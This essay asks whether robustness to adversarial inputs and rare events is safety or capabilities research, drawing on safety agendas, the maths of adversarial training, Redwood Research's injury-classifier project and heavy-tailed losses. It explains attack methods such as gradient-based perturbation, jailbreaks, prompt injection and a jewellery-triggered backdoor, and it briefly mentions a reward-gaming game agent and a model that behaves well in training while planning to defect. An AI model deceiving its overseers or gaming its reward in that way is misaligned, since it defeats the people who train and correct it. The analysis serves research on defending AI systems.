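# Is Robustness to Adversaries and Rare Events Safety Research or Capabilities Research?

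## Robustness and its place in machine learning safety agendas

In machine learning, robustness is how well a system keeps behaving as intended when an attacker manipulates its inputs, or when the inputs are unusual or unlike its training data. A machine learning system learns its behaviour from examples rather than programmer-written rules, and it usually works best on inputs that resemble those examples. Attackers can search for inputs that make it fail, and such inputs also arise in ordinary use.

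Researchers disagree about whether repairing this weakness is safety research, which tries to keep AI systems from causing harm, or capabilities research, which tries to make them better at tasks. Several safety research agendas give robustness a prominent place. Critics answer that a system that fails less often is mainly a more useful system, so the work belongs with capabilities. The classification affects funding and careers. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) warn in *Safetywashing*, a study of safety benchmarks, that grant applicants have an incentive to present capabilities work as safety work.

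### Inputs that an attacker chooses

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered or composed to make a model get it wrong. The alteration can be crude and require no programming. In an example from *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, by the research nonprofit FAR.AI (2023), an attacker puts a misleading written word into a photograph, and OpenAI's image-recognition model CLIP labels the image according to the word instead of the object.

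How much an attack matters depends on who could carry it out, so researchers write down a threat model, a statement of what an attacker may change, know and try. Under a threat model for a malware detector, the attacker might be able to rewrite any part of a program as long as it still does its damage, and submit a hundred trial versions to see the verdicts, but not see the detector's code. FAR.AI grades the attacker's knowledge from black box (a general idea of the methods in use) through gray box (the chance to submit queries) to white box (the model's internal parameters and source code). Usage varies, and other researchers call a system black box when outsiders can query it.

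One narrow threat model has dominated the academic literature. In a small-perturbation attack, also called a norm-bounded attack, the attacker starts from a real image x and may submit any altered image x′ that satisfies

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

where ε is the attacker's budget and the norm ‖·‖ is some measure of the total change. A common choice of norm is the largest change to any single number in the image. Ren and colleagues tested image classifiers with a budget of 8/255. Computers usually store the strength of each colour in a pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, so under the largest-change norm a value of 100 could move anywhere between 92 and 108. A person would hardly notice.

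The attack, projected gradient descent, alters an image in small, repeated steps. At each step, a program calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the model's error. It shifts every value slightly in that direction, then trims any changes that exceed the allowed limit. After a few dozen steps, the image still looks the same to a human, but the classifier may identify a different object.

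Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test inputs that a model gets right, and robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under a specified attack. DiffPure, a leading defence at the time FAR.AI wrote, had a clean accuracy of 74% on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and a robust accuracy of 43% against changes of up to 4/255. An attacker limited to changes that small could therefore turn roughly two in five of the model's correct answers into wrong ones.

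A robust accuracy figure means little without its threat model. A stronger attack may also lower it, so some researchers prefer certified accuracy, the share of inputs for which they can guarantee that no attack within the perturbation budget (the largest change allowed) succeeds. Certified accuracy still depends heavily on the budget. For DensePure, another defence that FAR.AI discusses, it fell from 77.8% to 54.6% when the budget grew from 0.5/255 to 1.5/255, though changes of either size are invisible to the eye. These budgets are measured with a norm that adds up changes across the whole image.

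The usual defence is adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked inputs so that it learns to withstand them. The developer runs an attack against the current model on a batch of training images, then trains the model on the attacked images with their correct labels. The updated model has different weak points, so the developer attacks it again. The procedure is similar for a chatbot, with disguised harmful requests as the inputs and refusals as the correct answers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), an agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, calls adversarial training a standard but flawed defence.

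Small perturbations are convenient to study because the rules are exact, but real attackers have no reason to follow those rules. As Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) point out in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a malicious program only has to get past the detector; it need not look almost identical to a harmless one. Someone trying to get a film past a copyright filter can rotate the picture.

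Attacks on language models take different forms. In a jailbreak, a user's input gets the model to do something its safeguards forbid. These safeguards are training or filters meant to stop the model from giving harmful help or obeying an intruder. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its developer or user. The text may be hidden in a web page that the model reads on a user's behalf. Neither attack has a bound ε on how much the attacker can change the input, and judging whether the model has failed may take some thought.

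### Inputs that nobody chose

Systems can also fail without an attacker because of distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives in use. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings. It does very badly on noisy recordings and often assigns high confidence to its wrong transcriptions. The high confidence is worse than the errors themselves because nobody is warned that something is wrong. A medical classifier could give a wrong diagnosis with so much certainty that no doctor looks at the case.

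Amodei and colleagues distinguish the distribution a system is trained on from the one it faces in deployment. They want the system to often perform well on the deployment distribution, and to detect when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or ask a person. A system could detect its poor performance without often performing well, which suggests that robustness covers more than getting answers right.

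The long tail is the large collection of situations that are each rare but together matter. Stop signs are the standard illustration. Hendrycks and colleagues list signs that lean, signs behind obstacles and signs made of lights. They also list signs a driver should ignore, such as those printed on a shirt, fixed to an open gate, or held upside down by a traffic officer. If there were ten thousand such oddities and a car had a one-in-a-million chance per mile of meeting each, it would meet one about every hundred miles, and testing against any single oddity would hardly help.

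A black swan is a rare, high-impact event that lies further out than the long tail, beyond what past experience led people to expect. It differs from long-tail events partly because nobody has thought of it, so engineers can't collect examples in advance as they can list and collect photographs of strange stop signs.

Attacks and accidents are different dangers, though the remedies may overlap. An attacker searches for the worst input available, while accidents involve bad inputs that occasionally arise by chance. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, as a prospect for research, that a system built to withstand the worst an adversary can do might also handle these chance inputs better.

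### The 2021 agenda

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* is the agenda most directly in dispute because it puts robustness first among its four areas of work. The others are monitoring, alignment and systemic safety.

Robustness there means building models that withstand adversaries, unusual situations and black swans. Monitoring means finding hazards in time, such as a backdoor in a face-recognition lock. A backdoor is a hidden trigger planted during training, and this lock works normally for everyone but opens for any intruder who wears a particular piece of jewellery. Alignment concerns the goals a system pursues and the difficulty of writing down what people value. For example, a program that learned to play a boat-racing game got a high score by going the wrong way, catching fire and ramming other boats, without finishing the race. Systemic safety applies machine learning to dangers in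 a system's surroundings, for instance by finding and repairing insecure code in the software the system runs on.

The authors regard the areas as layers of protection, each of which stops some failures that the others miss. A model with well-chosen goals could still fail in a black swan event, or an attacker could subvert it.

They divide robustness into two parts, one for black swans and tail risk and one for adversaries. For tail risk, they propose harsher tests, including simulated shocks and data unlike anything a system has encountered, and methods for systems to adapt while in use. They also want researchers to look beyond misclassified images to what they call competent errors. For example, a digital assistant might be able to book a flight with a credit card but book one to the wrong city. For adversaries, they ask researchers to relax the requirement that perturbations be small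 and to study attacks that people can see or whose form the defender does not know beforehand.

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" defines machine learning safety research as work "aimed at making the adoption of ML more beneficial", with particular emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks. It concentrates on cases where greater capabilities can be expected to reduce safety, or where safety problems will otherwise get harder during the 2020s.

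The definition takes adoption for granted and is concerned with making it go better, so the charge that robust systems will spread faster does not by itself put robustness outside the field. The added sentence is more demanding, because it gives the authors less reason to concentrate on robustness problems if those problems shrink on their own as models improve. Whether they do shrink is an empirical question.

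The authors also answer the objection that companies will do this work anyway. They grant that companies have incentives to make systems partly robust, but argue that these incentives tend not to cover long-tail events outside prior experience. Their answer reflects a broader distrust of competition. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX, which they say Boeing developed with unsafe design choices to keep pace with its rivals. Two of the planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

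The claim depends heavily on the word "partly", and Hendrycks and colleagues do not measure where the incentives end. They also make the claim only about tail events. For adversaries, they argue that defences are technically hard and struggle to keep pace with attacks, which would be true whether or not companies were eager to pay for them.

### Where other agendas put robustness

Five years earlier, Amodei and colleagues had drawn the boundary differently. They named five research problems concerning accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that arises from poor design. One is robustness to distributional shift. In their example, a cleaning robot trained on a factory floor might use harsh chemicals on an office carpet or, never having encountered a pet, try to wash one with soap. The other four problems are side effects, systems that game their reward, supervision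 that is impractical to provide often, and dangerous experiments during learning.

None of the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" involves attackers. The paper mentions them near the end, under security, in a list of related problems that also includes privacy and fairness. It calls such research urgent and promising but does not count it as accident research. Two of the paper's six authors, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, later co-wrote the 2021 agenda "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety", in which adversaries make up half of the first topic, robustness.

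By 2026 the emphasis had moved again. Casper and colleagues define robust systems as ones that continue to behave as intended under a broad range of circumstances, including unfamiliar inputs and inputs designed to cause failure. They sort safety research into four pillars: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, controlling systems after release, and preparing society for failures. Adversarial robustness has its own heading in the development pillar, where the discussion is almost entirely about safeguards. They cite a competition that produced more than 60,000 successful attacks on the safeguards of 19 commercial systems, but they also report that developers' efforts have made attacks take much more work. Defences against prompt injection come under the same heading.

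The agenda gives less space to unfamiliar inputs, which appear in the definition and in a mention of robustness testing as a way to verify a system in novel contexts. Because it deals with general-purpose AI, it expressly excludes self-driving cars, and therefore the stop sign examples that did much to motivate the work in 2021. A persuasive argument about robustness against one of these agendas may therefore not apply to another.

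Safety agendas can include a research area without giving it high priority. *Expert Survey* (2025) collected specialists' ratings of research areas in AI reliability and security. Adversarial robustness to perturbations ranked 65th, with average ratings of 3.25 for importance and 3 for tractability. Defences against poisoned data and backdoors ranked 36th, with an average of 3.75 for both. Only four people rated each area, so replacing one respondent could have changed either area's rank considerably.

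The agendas also distinguish robustness from safety. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of systems that act on a user's behalf, describes safety as not causing harm and robustness as staying reliable in poor conditions, and treats robustness as often necessary for safety but not sufficient. Hendrycks and colleagues give an extreme example, though they use it to argue for better institutions. Nuclear weapons are a dependable technology, but they were very far from safe during the Cold War.

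### The rival view and four tests

The opposing view is that robustness is the same thing as general capability. Ren and colleagues include the case for it in a list of arguments on both sides, and they label every argument dubious because they want measurements to settle the question. One argument is that autonomous vehicles are not in wide use because they are not robust enough, so more robustness would mean more capability. Another is that a model that withstands attack must have learned better internal representations of its inputs and will cope with harder cases generally, which is much of what people mean by intelligence. A third is that robustness research is unnecessary because a superintelligent system would not misread a picture over a few altered pixels, so progress in capabilities will solve the problem.

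Supporters of safety research concede part of this. Casper and colleagues say that doubts about reliability and security are a leading obstacle to the adoption of AI agents, and they call progress on these problems "as much an enabler of innovation as a safeguard". They mean this as an argument for the work, but a critic who fears that AI is spreading too fast could take it as a reason to leave the work to the companies that profit from it.

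Some principle is needed for sorting research into one category or the other, and the candidates can pull apart. Imagine a team that teaches a driving system to recognise stop signs behind branches. Its members may care only about saving lives. They work on rare failures. Their employer ends up with a car that it can sell in more cities. Four tests recur in the debate:

1. The researcher's motive. Work counts as safety research if the people who do it mean to reduce harm from AI, a reading that the words "aimed at" in the 2021 definition invite.
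2. Worst case or average case. Richard Ngo (2024), in *Defining alignment research*, asks whether the work tries to prevent a model's worst behaviour, however rare, or to raise its typical performance; he files adversarial robustness under the worst case.
3. Safety relative to general capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, want researchers to show that a method improves safety more than it improves general capabilities, the abilities that raise performance across many tasks, such as reasoning and prediction. A gain in capability that arises as a side effect of safety research they call a capabilities externality.
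4. Commercial value. If the result makes a product worth more, or lets a company deploy it sooner, this test counts the work towards capabilities, whether or not the underlying model has become any more intelligent.

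## Worst-case and average-case performance as the dividing line

Richard Ngo's test rests on the difference between average and worst-case performance. Machine learning has exact definitions of both, and adversarial training combines them.

### Average loss, worst-case loss and the ground between

A loss is a number for how wrong a model's answer is. L(θ, x, y) stands for the loss of a model with parameters θ, the adjustable numbers that training sets, when it receives the input x and the correct answer is y. Ordinary training searches for the parameters with the lowest average loss:

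min_θ E_D [ L(θ, x, y) ]

D is the data distribution, or how often each pair of input and answer occurs, and E_D is the average over pairs drawn from D. An input that occurs once in a million cases gets a millionth of the weight, so a model can fail badly on it with almost no effect on its score.

Worst-case training would replace the average with a maximum:

min_θ max_(x,y) L(θ, x, y)

Worst-case performance is the model's maximum loss over every input it could receive, however unlikely, so one disastrous input determines the score. Nobody can search all possible inputs, so developers settle for a measure between the worst case and the average case.

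Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote down the compromise behind adversarial training:

min_θ E_D [ max_(δ∈S) L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In this min-max objective, δ is the attacker's change to the input, and S is the set of changes the threat model allows, such as all changes within the budget ε. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the allowed change that does the most damage, given this model and this image. The outer minimum is the developer's problem of finding parameters that keep that damage small.

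The min-max objective still averages over images, because E_D is outside the maximum. The attacker picks the worst change to each image but does not pick the image. For example, suppose two models are tested on 100 images under the worst allowed attack. The first has a loss of 0 on 99 images and 10 on the last, while the second has a loss of 0.2 on all 100. The first model does better on the min-max objective, with an average loss of 0.1 against 0.2, but the second does better on a true worst-case objective, with a maximum loss of 0.2 against 10.

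Results in this literature are averages too. Mądry and colleagues' best models correctly classified more than 89% of handwritten digits and 46% of the small photographs in the CIFAR10 dataset under the strongest attacks the team tried. Even the inner maximum is an estimate. The team restarted its attack 100,000 times on single images and kept finding similar losses, but could not rule out a much worse change that the attack had missed.

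Distributionally robust optimisation puts the maximum outside the average. The developer names a set U of distributions that the model might face, and minimises the average loss under the worst of them:

min_θ max_(Q∈U) E_Q [ L(θ, x, y) ]

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) describes a training method for data that fall into known groups. The method minimises the average loss on whichever group has the highest. Suppose 95% of a hospital's scans come from new machines and 5% from old ones. A model with error rates of 1% on the new machines and 20% on the old has an overall error rate of 1.95%. Another model, with rates of 3% and 5%, has an overall rate of 3.1%. Ordinary training selects for the first model because its overall error is lower, while the group method selects for the second because its worst group has an error rate of 5% rather than 20%.

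The choice of U determines how close the method comes to either extreme. If U contains only D, the formula reduces to ordinary average loss. If U includes distributions that put all their weight on a single input, it becomes the full worst case. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns that a badly chosen U produces overly pessimistic models built for implausible conditions. Adversarial training also fits this scheme, with U containing every distribution an attacker could produce by making allowed changes to inputs from D.

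In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) propose another intermediate goal, robustness to most of the allowed changes instead of all of them. They describe average-case training as accurate but brittle, and worst-case training as robust but too conservative. Average and worst case are therefore the ends of a scale, and most robustness research falls somewhere along it.

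### Ngo's case for a worst-case focus

Ngo proposed his test in *Defining alignment research* because he thinks the more obvious test, which sorts research by its effects, fails. Under that test, work counts as alignment if it helps people give AI systems the goals they intend, and as capabilities if it makes the systems more capable. He argues that these effects are hard to foresee because important discoveries tend to spread across fields. Darwin's study of barnacles and finches, for example, led him to principles governing all life. Within AI, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, has made language models both more obedient and better at carrying out tasks coherently. Methods for catching a model's mistakes may also become important for producing training data.

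Researchers who agreed about the effects would still disagree about which are good. Ngo contrasts Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who considers most existing research useless or harmful, with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who has defended work on RLHF and on language model agents. Most machine learning research improves performance in some narrow domain and is unlikely to help in others. Ngo calls this applications research and counts it as neither alignment nor capabilities. Work on a better malware detector might well fall into this category.

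One commenter on the post preferred to classify research by the researcher's goals, since people usually state them. Ngo replied with the example of Chris Olah, who is known for studying the insides of neural networks. Ngo credits Olah with doing more for alignment than almost anyone else, but under the commenter's definition, someone could read all of Olah's work and still not know whether it was alignment research. Ngo also feared that grants would go to applicants who said the right things.

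He looks instead for distinguishing features of the research itself, one of which is a focus on the worst case. Alignment researchers mainly want to prevent misbehaviour that may be very rare and may arise mostly when a model predicts that nobody will detect it. He compares this to computer security. Ideally, every software engineer would build security in from the start, but it takes different skills and typically doesn't happen unless some team has it as a main priority. He sees a similar pressure in AI to sacrifice worst-case performance for average-case performance.

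The other mark is an interest in a model's cognition, what goes on inside it, as opposed to its outward behaviour. Ngo combines the two in a table, with a middle column for cases that are bad but not the worst. These are his examples, with short explanations:

| | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Engineering** | Scaling (larger models, more data) | RLHF | Adversarial robustness |
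| **Behaviourist science** | Optimisation science (how training finds good parameters) | Scalable oversight (supervising AI on work that people struggle to check) | AI control (limiting the harm from a model that may be working against its users) |
| **Cognitivist science** | Concept-based interpretability (finding human concepts inside a model) | Mechanistic interpretability (working out a model's internal computations) | Agent foundations (theory of goal-directed systems) |

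Adversarial robustness goes in the worst-case column because attackers look for a model's worst behaviour. It goes in the engineering row because Ngo finds the best defences "fairly hacky and unprincipled", despite much rigorous research on adversarial examples.

He then defines alignment research as work near the bottom-right corner of the table and capabilities research as work near the top left. Adversarial robustness is at the top right, equally far from both. He closes with a broader definition, writing that to promote alignment is to advance "worst-case and/or cognitivist" research, which includes robustness because it concerns the worst case. He calls the exact placements subjective and expects them to change. The standard attacks once made image models mislabel pictures. Many now make language models ignore their developers' instructions, and he expects future attacks to make models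 actively try to cause harm.

Ngo's own objection to sorting research by its effects still applies in part to the worst-case criterion. A team can aim at rare failures and mostly improve typical performance, much as work on making language models obedient also made them more capable. The criterion is still easier to apply, because a reader can usually tell from a paper's experiments which kind of failure the team was targeting, without predicting what others will do with the results.

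### Whether the two goals compete

Some people reject any such division because they think safety is just a special case of capability, so capabilities research will eventually produce it. Leo Gao calls this *the special case fallacy*. Gao points out that, by the same reasoning, people who want to reach the moon should build ladders, because reaching the moon is a special case of getting far from the Earth and a ladder takes a person slightly farther from it.

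Gao also makes the stronger claim that average-case and worst-case performance "fight for the same resources", so improving one generally harms the other, and more robust neural networks are generally less capable. Robey and colleagues likewise report that adversarial training can reduce ordinary performance.

Gao suggests that the mechanism is superposition, in which a network stores so many concepts that they have to overlap. Suppose ten other concepts each overlap by a tenth with the concept of a stop sign. An ordinary image containing one of them adds 0.1 to the network's stop-sign signal, which is too little to matter. An image that activates all ten adds 1.0, as much as a real stop sign would. Ordinary images rarely do this, so the network can store more concepts with little loss in average performance, but an attacker can create such an image at will.

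Mądry and colleagues found that networks needed much more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify unattacked images, which fits this picture. The finding also suggests that a developer with enough computing power may not have to choose between worst-case and average-case performance, because it can use a larger network. Gao's claim is most convincing for a network of fixed size trained by known methods, since research could find new methods that improve both kinds of performance at once.

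If worst-case and average-case performance do compete, that supports Ngo's dividing line, because work that lowers a model's typical performance is hard to describe as capabilities research. One reply to Gao held that the argument is unnecessary, because making a model better at pursuing arbitrary goals is unlikely to make it safe unless somebody also steers it better, regardless of its worst-case performance.

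### When attacks are common

The line becomes less clear once attackers are numerous. Suppose a company must choose between two models. Model A fails on 2% of ordinary inputs and 10% of attacked ones. Model B fails on 0.5% of ordinary inputs and 90% of attacked ones. If p is the share of inputs that are attacks, the overall failure rates are:

A: 0.02(1 − p) + 0.10p

B: 0.005(1 − p) + 0.90p

With no attacks, B fails a quarter as often as A. The two fail equally often when p, the share of inputs that are attacks, is 0.015/0.815, or about 1.8%. Above that share, A fails less often. If 10% of inputs are attacks, A fails on 2.8% of all inputs and B on 9.45%.

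A team that started with B and produced A would have done worst-case work by Ngo's description. For a photo album that nobody attacks, that work makes the product worse. For a spam filter, where far more than 1.8% of messages may come from people trying to get past it, the same work raises average performance. A reviewer of Ngo's post pointed out that it isn't clear which distribution the "average" refers to. The reviewer would rather separate methods that suffice when people can tolerate failures and repair the system after each one from methods for situations where they cannot tolerate even one failure.

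That amendment accounts for the harm a failure does, which the overall rate ignores. If one successful attack does as much harm as a hundred ordinary mistakes, A becomes the better choice once about one input in 5,300 is an attack. The value of p can also change, because a model that fails 90% of the time under attack gives people a reason to attack it. Cryptographers avoid guessing such a number. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* recounts that the inventors of public key cryptography asked how two people could communicate privately even if an eavesdropper read every message between them.

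On strict worst-case loss, though, A may be no better than B, since an attacker can defeat either. If each attempt on A has an independent 10% chance of success, an attacker has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 22 attempts. A does better on average over hard inputs, which the min-max objective also rewards. For much robustness research, Ngo's distinction is therefore a matter of degree and depends on where people use the model.

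### Does adversarial training mostly boost capabilities?

In a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, Alex Ray disagrees with Ngo and calls adversarial training "foremost a capabilities booster". Ray argues that a team trains away the errors that are obvious to it, leaving only the invisible ones, which Ray considers an alignment problem in itself. Ray also conjectures that adversarial training removes some adversarial examples while adding others of a different kind, because defences against one attack often fail to protect against another. Ray adds that measuring the net effect would probably settle the matter.

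Ngo could answer that removing an error makes a model more capable in ordinary use only if the error was hurting the model's performance there. The team that turned B into A removed most of the failures under attack but made the model worse on everyday inputs. Ray's description fits best where attacks are common, or where the "attacks" are ordinary mistakes that the team happened to notice.

The two nearly agree about invisible problems. Ngo writes that adversarial methods are limited to what the adversary can find, and that the worst misbehaviour is hard to study because it is rare. He therefore wants a more principled science of worst cases. A defence that misses hidden failures may be a poor safety measure, but that alone does not make it capabilities research.

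The kind of error matters as well. *Some thoughts on why adversarial training might be useful* separates four situations. A model may have learned a bad shortcut, such as recognising images by faint noise in the training pictures. It may be deceptive, behaving well in training while planning to defect later. It may be generally well aligned but have weak points that let an adversary turn it against its users. Or it may be incompetent, like a driving system that fails to notice an oncoming car. Ray's account fits incompetence well and deception badly, since training away a plan to defect need not make a model better at any task. For borderline cases, the post suggests asking whether the problem will get better or worse as models become more capable. If it will get better, it looks more like a capability failure.

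Ray also objected to the work of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that was trying to stop a story-writing system from describing injuries. Ray argued that a capable language model must be free to write about knives and about cutting food, and that it can combine these concepts to describe an injury. One reply was that Redwood aimed to learn how to make a model that never tries to do a particular thing it understands and could do, not to remove the concept of injury.

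### An early attempt at near-zero failure

Redwood's project is hard to place on either side of Ngo's line, because the team set out to do worst-case research and later judged many of its system's failures to be failures of capability. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) wanted to avoid even a single catastrophic failure in use while keeping average performance good. They used fictional injury as a harmless stand-in for catastrophe. One language model took three sentences of fan fiction and generated a fourth. A second model, the classifier, estimated the chance that the new sentence introduced an injury and blocked it if that estimate was above a threshold.

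The team trained the baseline classifier on 166,210 labelled snippets, then ran three rounds of attack and retraining. In the first, contractors wrote injurious passages that the classifier scored as safe. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased those passages. In the third, contractors rewrote passages with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested substitutes, ranked by how far each would lower the classifier's score. Every classifier in the comparison trained on the same number of snippets, with attacks replacing ordinary examples, so any gain came from the kind of data rather than the amount.

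The final classifier blocked anything it scored above a strict threshold of 0.18%, so it rejected about a quarter of harmless snippets. The system could tolerate these rejections because it drew another proposal after each one.

| | Baseline classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a successful attack, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a successful attack, without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
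| Injurious snippets missed, out of 2,447 in ordinary data | 2 | 2 |
| Harmless snippets rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Raters' preference for filtered over unfiltered text (50% means no loss of quality) | 49.3% | 49.4% |

Attacks took about twice as long, and ordinary performance hardly changed. These figures show neither the improvement Ray describes nor the decline Gao's argument would predict. But they are weak evidence against either, because with two misses before and two after, the true miss rate could have doubled or halved without anyone noticing, even in a test set of 100,033 snippets.

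Doubling the time an attacker needed also fell far short of the project's aim, a system that never produced an injury as far as the team could tell. Four months later, Daniel Ziegler wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022) that the tone of Redwood's original announcement had been too positive. Adversarial training had not reduced the failure rate on random samples. After about 40 minutes with the tool, a colleague produced a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier put the chance of injury at 0.10%, low enough to let the passage through. Ziegler suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to spot signs of the contractors' attacks, without becoming more robust to anything else.

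He wrote that many of the failures had little to do with alignment. The classifier had only 304 million parameters, and it could let a scene through because it failed to recognise that the scene involved an injury. A much bigger model would have improved the results without teaching the team much about alignment. In the comments, Quintin Pope reported that GPT-3 also misjudged the exploding-eyes passage when asked directly, but identified the violence when he had it go through the text step by step. Nate Thomas, a co-author of the paper, replied that the passage was an attack on a different model, and that the relevant test was how easily someone could find a failure by attacking GPT-3 itself.

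The project's aims and methods place it under worst-case engineering in Ngo's table, but scaling, Ngo's central example of capabilities research, was also a likely way to improve its results. To avoid this problem, Ziegler suggested choosing tasks in which causing a catastrophe takes skill, such as hacking into the data centre the AI runs in and feeding the operators false data. A weak model could not do this, so researchers could not attribute a failure on such a task to incompetence, or expect to remove it just by building a bigger model.

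## Rare events and heavy-tailed losses as a reason for robustness research

Redwood's team counted missed injuries without weighing how bad each one was. Real accidents differ enormously in severity, and the main argument for treating rare failures as a safety problem is that a few of them may cause most of the harm. Whether they do depends on how often losses of each size occur.

### Thin and heavy tails

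The tail of a loss distribution is the part that covers the largest losses. In a thin-tailed distribution, the chance of a loss falls so fast with its size that huge losses add little to the total. In the exponential distribution, which is the usual benchmark, if one loss in a thousand exceeds some size, only one in a million exceeds twice that size.

A heavy tail falls off more slowly than any exponential curve. The standard example is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss L exceeds x is

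P(L > x) = (m/x)^α, for x ≥ m

where m is the smallest possible loss and α is the tail index. A lower α means a heavier tail. Doubling the size of a loss divides its chance by 2^α, however large the loss already is. With α = 1.2 that divisor is about 2.3, so if one loss in a thousand exceeds some size, about one in 2,300 exceeds twice that size.

The worst fraction q of losses are those above m·q^(−1/α). For α > 1, the average loss above any threshold is α/(α−1) times the threshold, and the average of all losses is αm/(α−1). Multiplying q by the average loss above the threshold, and dividing by the overall average, gives the share of total loss that the worst fraction causes:

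share = q^(1−1/α)

The worst 1% of events cause 0.01^(1/6), or about 46%, of total losses when α = 1.2, and about 5% when α = 3. If α is 1 or less, the theoretical average loss is infinite and the formula does not apply.

Suppose two teams each repair a system. One removes the mildest half of its failures, and the other removes the worst 1%.

| Repair | Fall in number of failures | Fall in total loss if α = 1.2 | Fall in total loss if α = 3 |
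|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the mildest half | 50% | 11% | 37% |
| Remove the worst 1% | 1% | 46% | 5% |

An average score such as accuracy counts every failure equally, so it ranks the first repair higher whatever the value of α. With the heavier tail, that choice is wrong by a factor of four. Weighting each failure by its harm would in principle correct the score without a worst-case objective. In practice, though, a tester who collects 100 failures at random has a 37% chance of finding none of the worst 1%.

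### What counts as a black swan

The term "black swan" comes from Nassim Nicholas Taleb, an essayist and former trader. In *On the Plumage of Birds*, the prologue to his book *The Black Swan*, he gives such an event three attributes. It lies outside regular expectations because nothing in the past convincingly points to its possibility, it has an extreme impact, and people afterwards make up explanations that make it look predictable. For Taleb, whether an event is a black swan depends on the observer, so the attacks of September 11, 2001 were one for the victims but not for the perpetrators.

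People often use the term for two other things. One is a known type of rare event, whose frequency people can estimate even if they have never seen one. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026), a study of insurance losses, calls such events gray swans and gives the example of a magnitude 8 earthquake near Philadelphia. The other is an unfamiliar input, which need not be rare or harmful. If a hospital replaces all its scanners, for example, its diagnostic model will receive unfamiliar images every day. Engineers can simulate the earthquake and collect images from the new scanners, but they can't simulate or collect data on an event that nobody has thought of.

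The 2021 agenda, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, deals with all of these under one heading. Its argument has roughly four steps, though Hendrycks and colleagues do not number them:

1. Losses from AI failures are heavy-tailed, so a few failures cause much of the harm.
2. Ordinary development neglects those failures.
3. Research can make systems behave better in such cases.
4. Research that does so is safety research.

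They expect the problem to grow because future systems will work in larger and more connected environments with more feedback loops. They add that matching human performance would not be enough, since even groups of people coped badly with the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19.

### The Flash Crash

Their leading example is the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010. They write that trading programs overreacted to odd market movements and set off a feedback loop, and that shares lost a trillion dollars in value within minutes.

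According to the official report by two US market regulators, quoted in *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017), a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts on an already volatile afternoon. These contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, were futures that track the S&P 500 share index. The company's program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, who buy and sell automatically within seconds, bought some of the contracts. Then, according to The Economist's *What caused the flash crash* (2010), they began selling forcefully and passing contracts rapidly among themselves. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. If volume doubled from 20,000 contracts a minute to 40,000, the program would raise its sales from 1,800 a minute to 3,600, even if no new buyer had appeared.

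Within 14 minutes, buy orders had shrunk to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day. The exchange's automatic safeguard then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices stabilised when trading resumed, and 36 minutes after the selling began they were almost back to where they had started.

Hendrycks and colleagues are right about the feedback loop, but the trillion dollars was wiped out only briefly, according to a Reuters report carried by NBC5 that put the figure at nearly $1 trillion. The lasting losses fell on people who traded at the wrong moment. More than 20,000 trades, many of them for retail customers, went through at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier.

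The word "overreacted" is also doubtful. Kirilenko and colleagues compared second-by-second trading with that of the three previous days and found that the high-frequency traders kept to the same pattern while prices fell. The sell program also followed its instructions. The problem was that those instructions ignored price, in a market where the intermediaries together never held a net position of more than 6,000 contracts. The official report describes a fixed selling rule, not a system that had learned from data, so the crash is at best an analogy for machine learning failures.

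The crash was not clearly a black swan either. The exchange had built its safeguard to stop this kind of cascade, and economists had published a model in 2008 of how a sudden excess of sell orders could crash a market without any bad news. The exchange's engineers already knew about this type of rare event, but the crash may well have been a black swan in Taleb's sense to an investor whose automatic order sold shares at a fraction of their value.

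### Whether AI losses are heavy-tailed

Insurance claims would be the natural evidence of how heavy-tailed AI losses are, but *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) reports that systematic claim histories for AI agents do not yet exist, and takes loss sizes from scenarios instead. Other modellers also have to assume the shape of the tail. *Dark Speculation* (2025) borrows an insurance model in which losses of random size arrive at random times, and in one simple version the sizes follow the thin-tailed exponential distribution. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) adds a small probability of extreme failure drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution, and suggests that experts choose both the probability and the heaviness of the tail by judgement. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*,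 analyses how sudden jumps in an AI system's behaviour could produce heavy tails, but notes that data are scarce.

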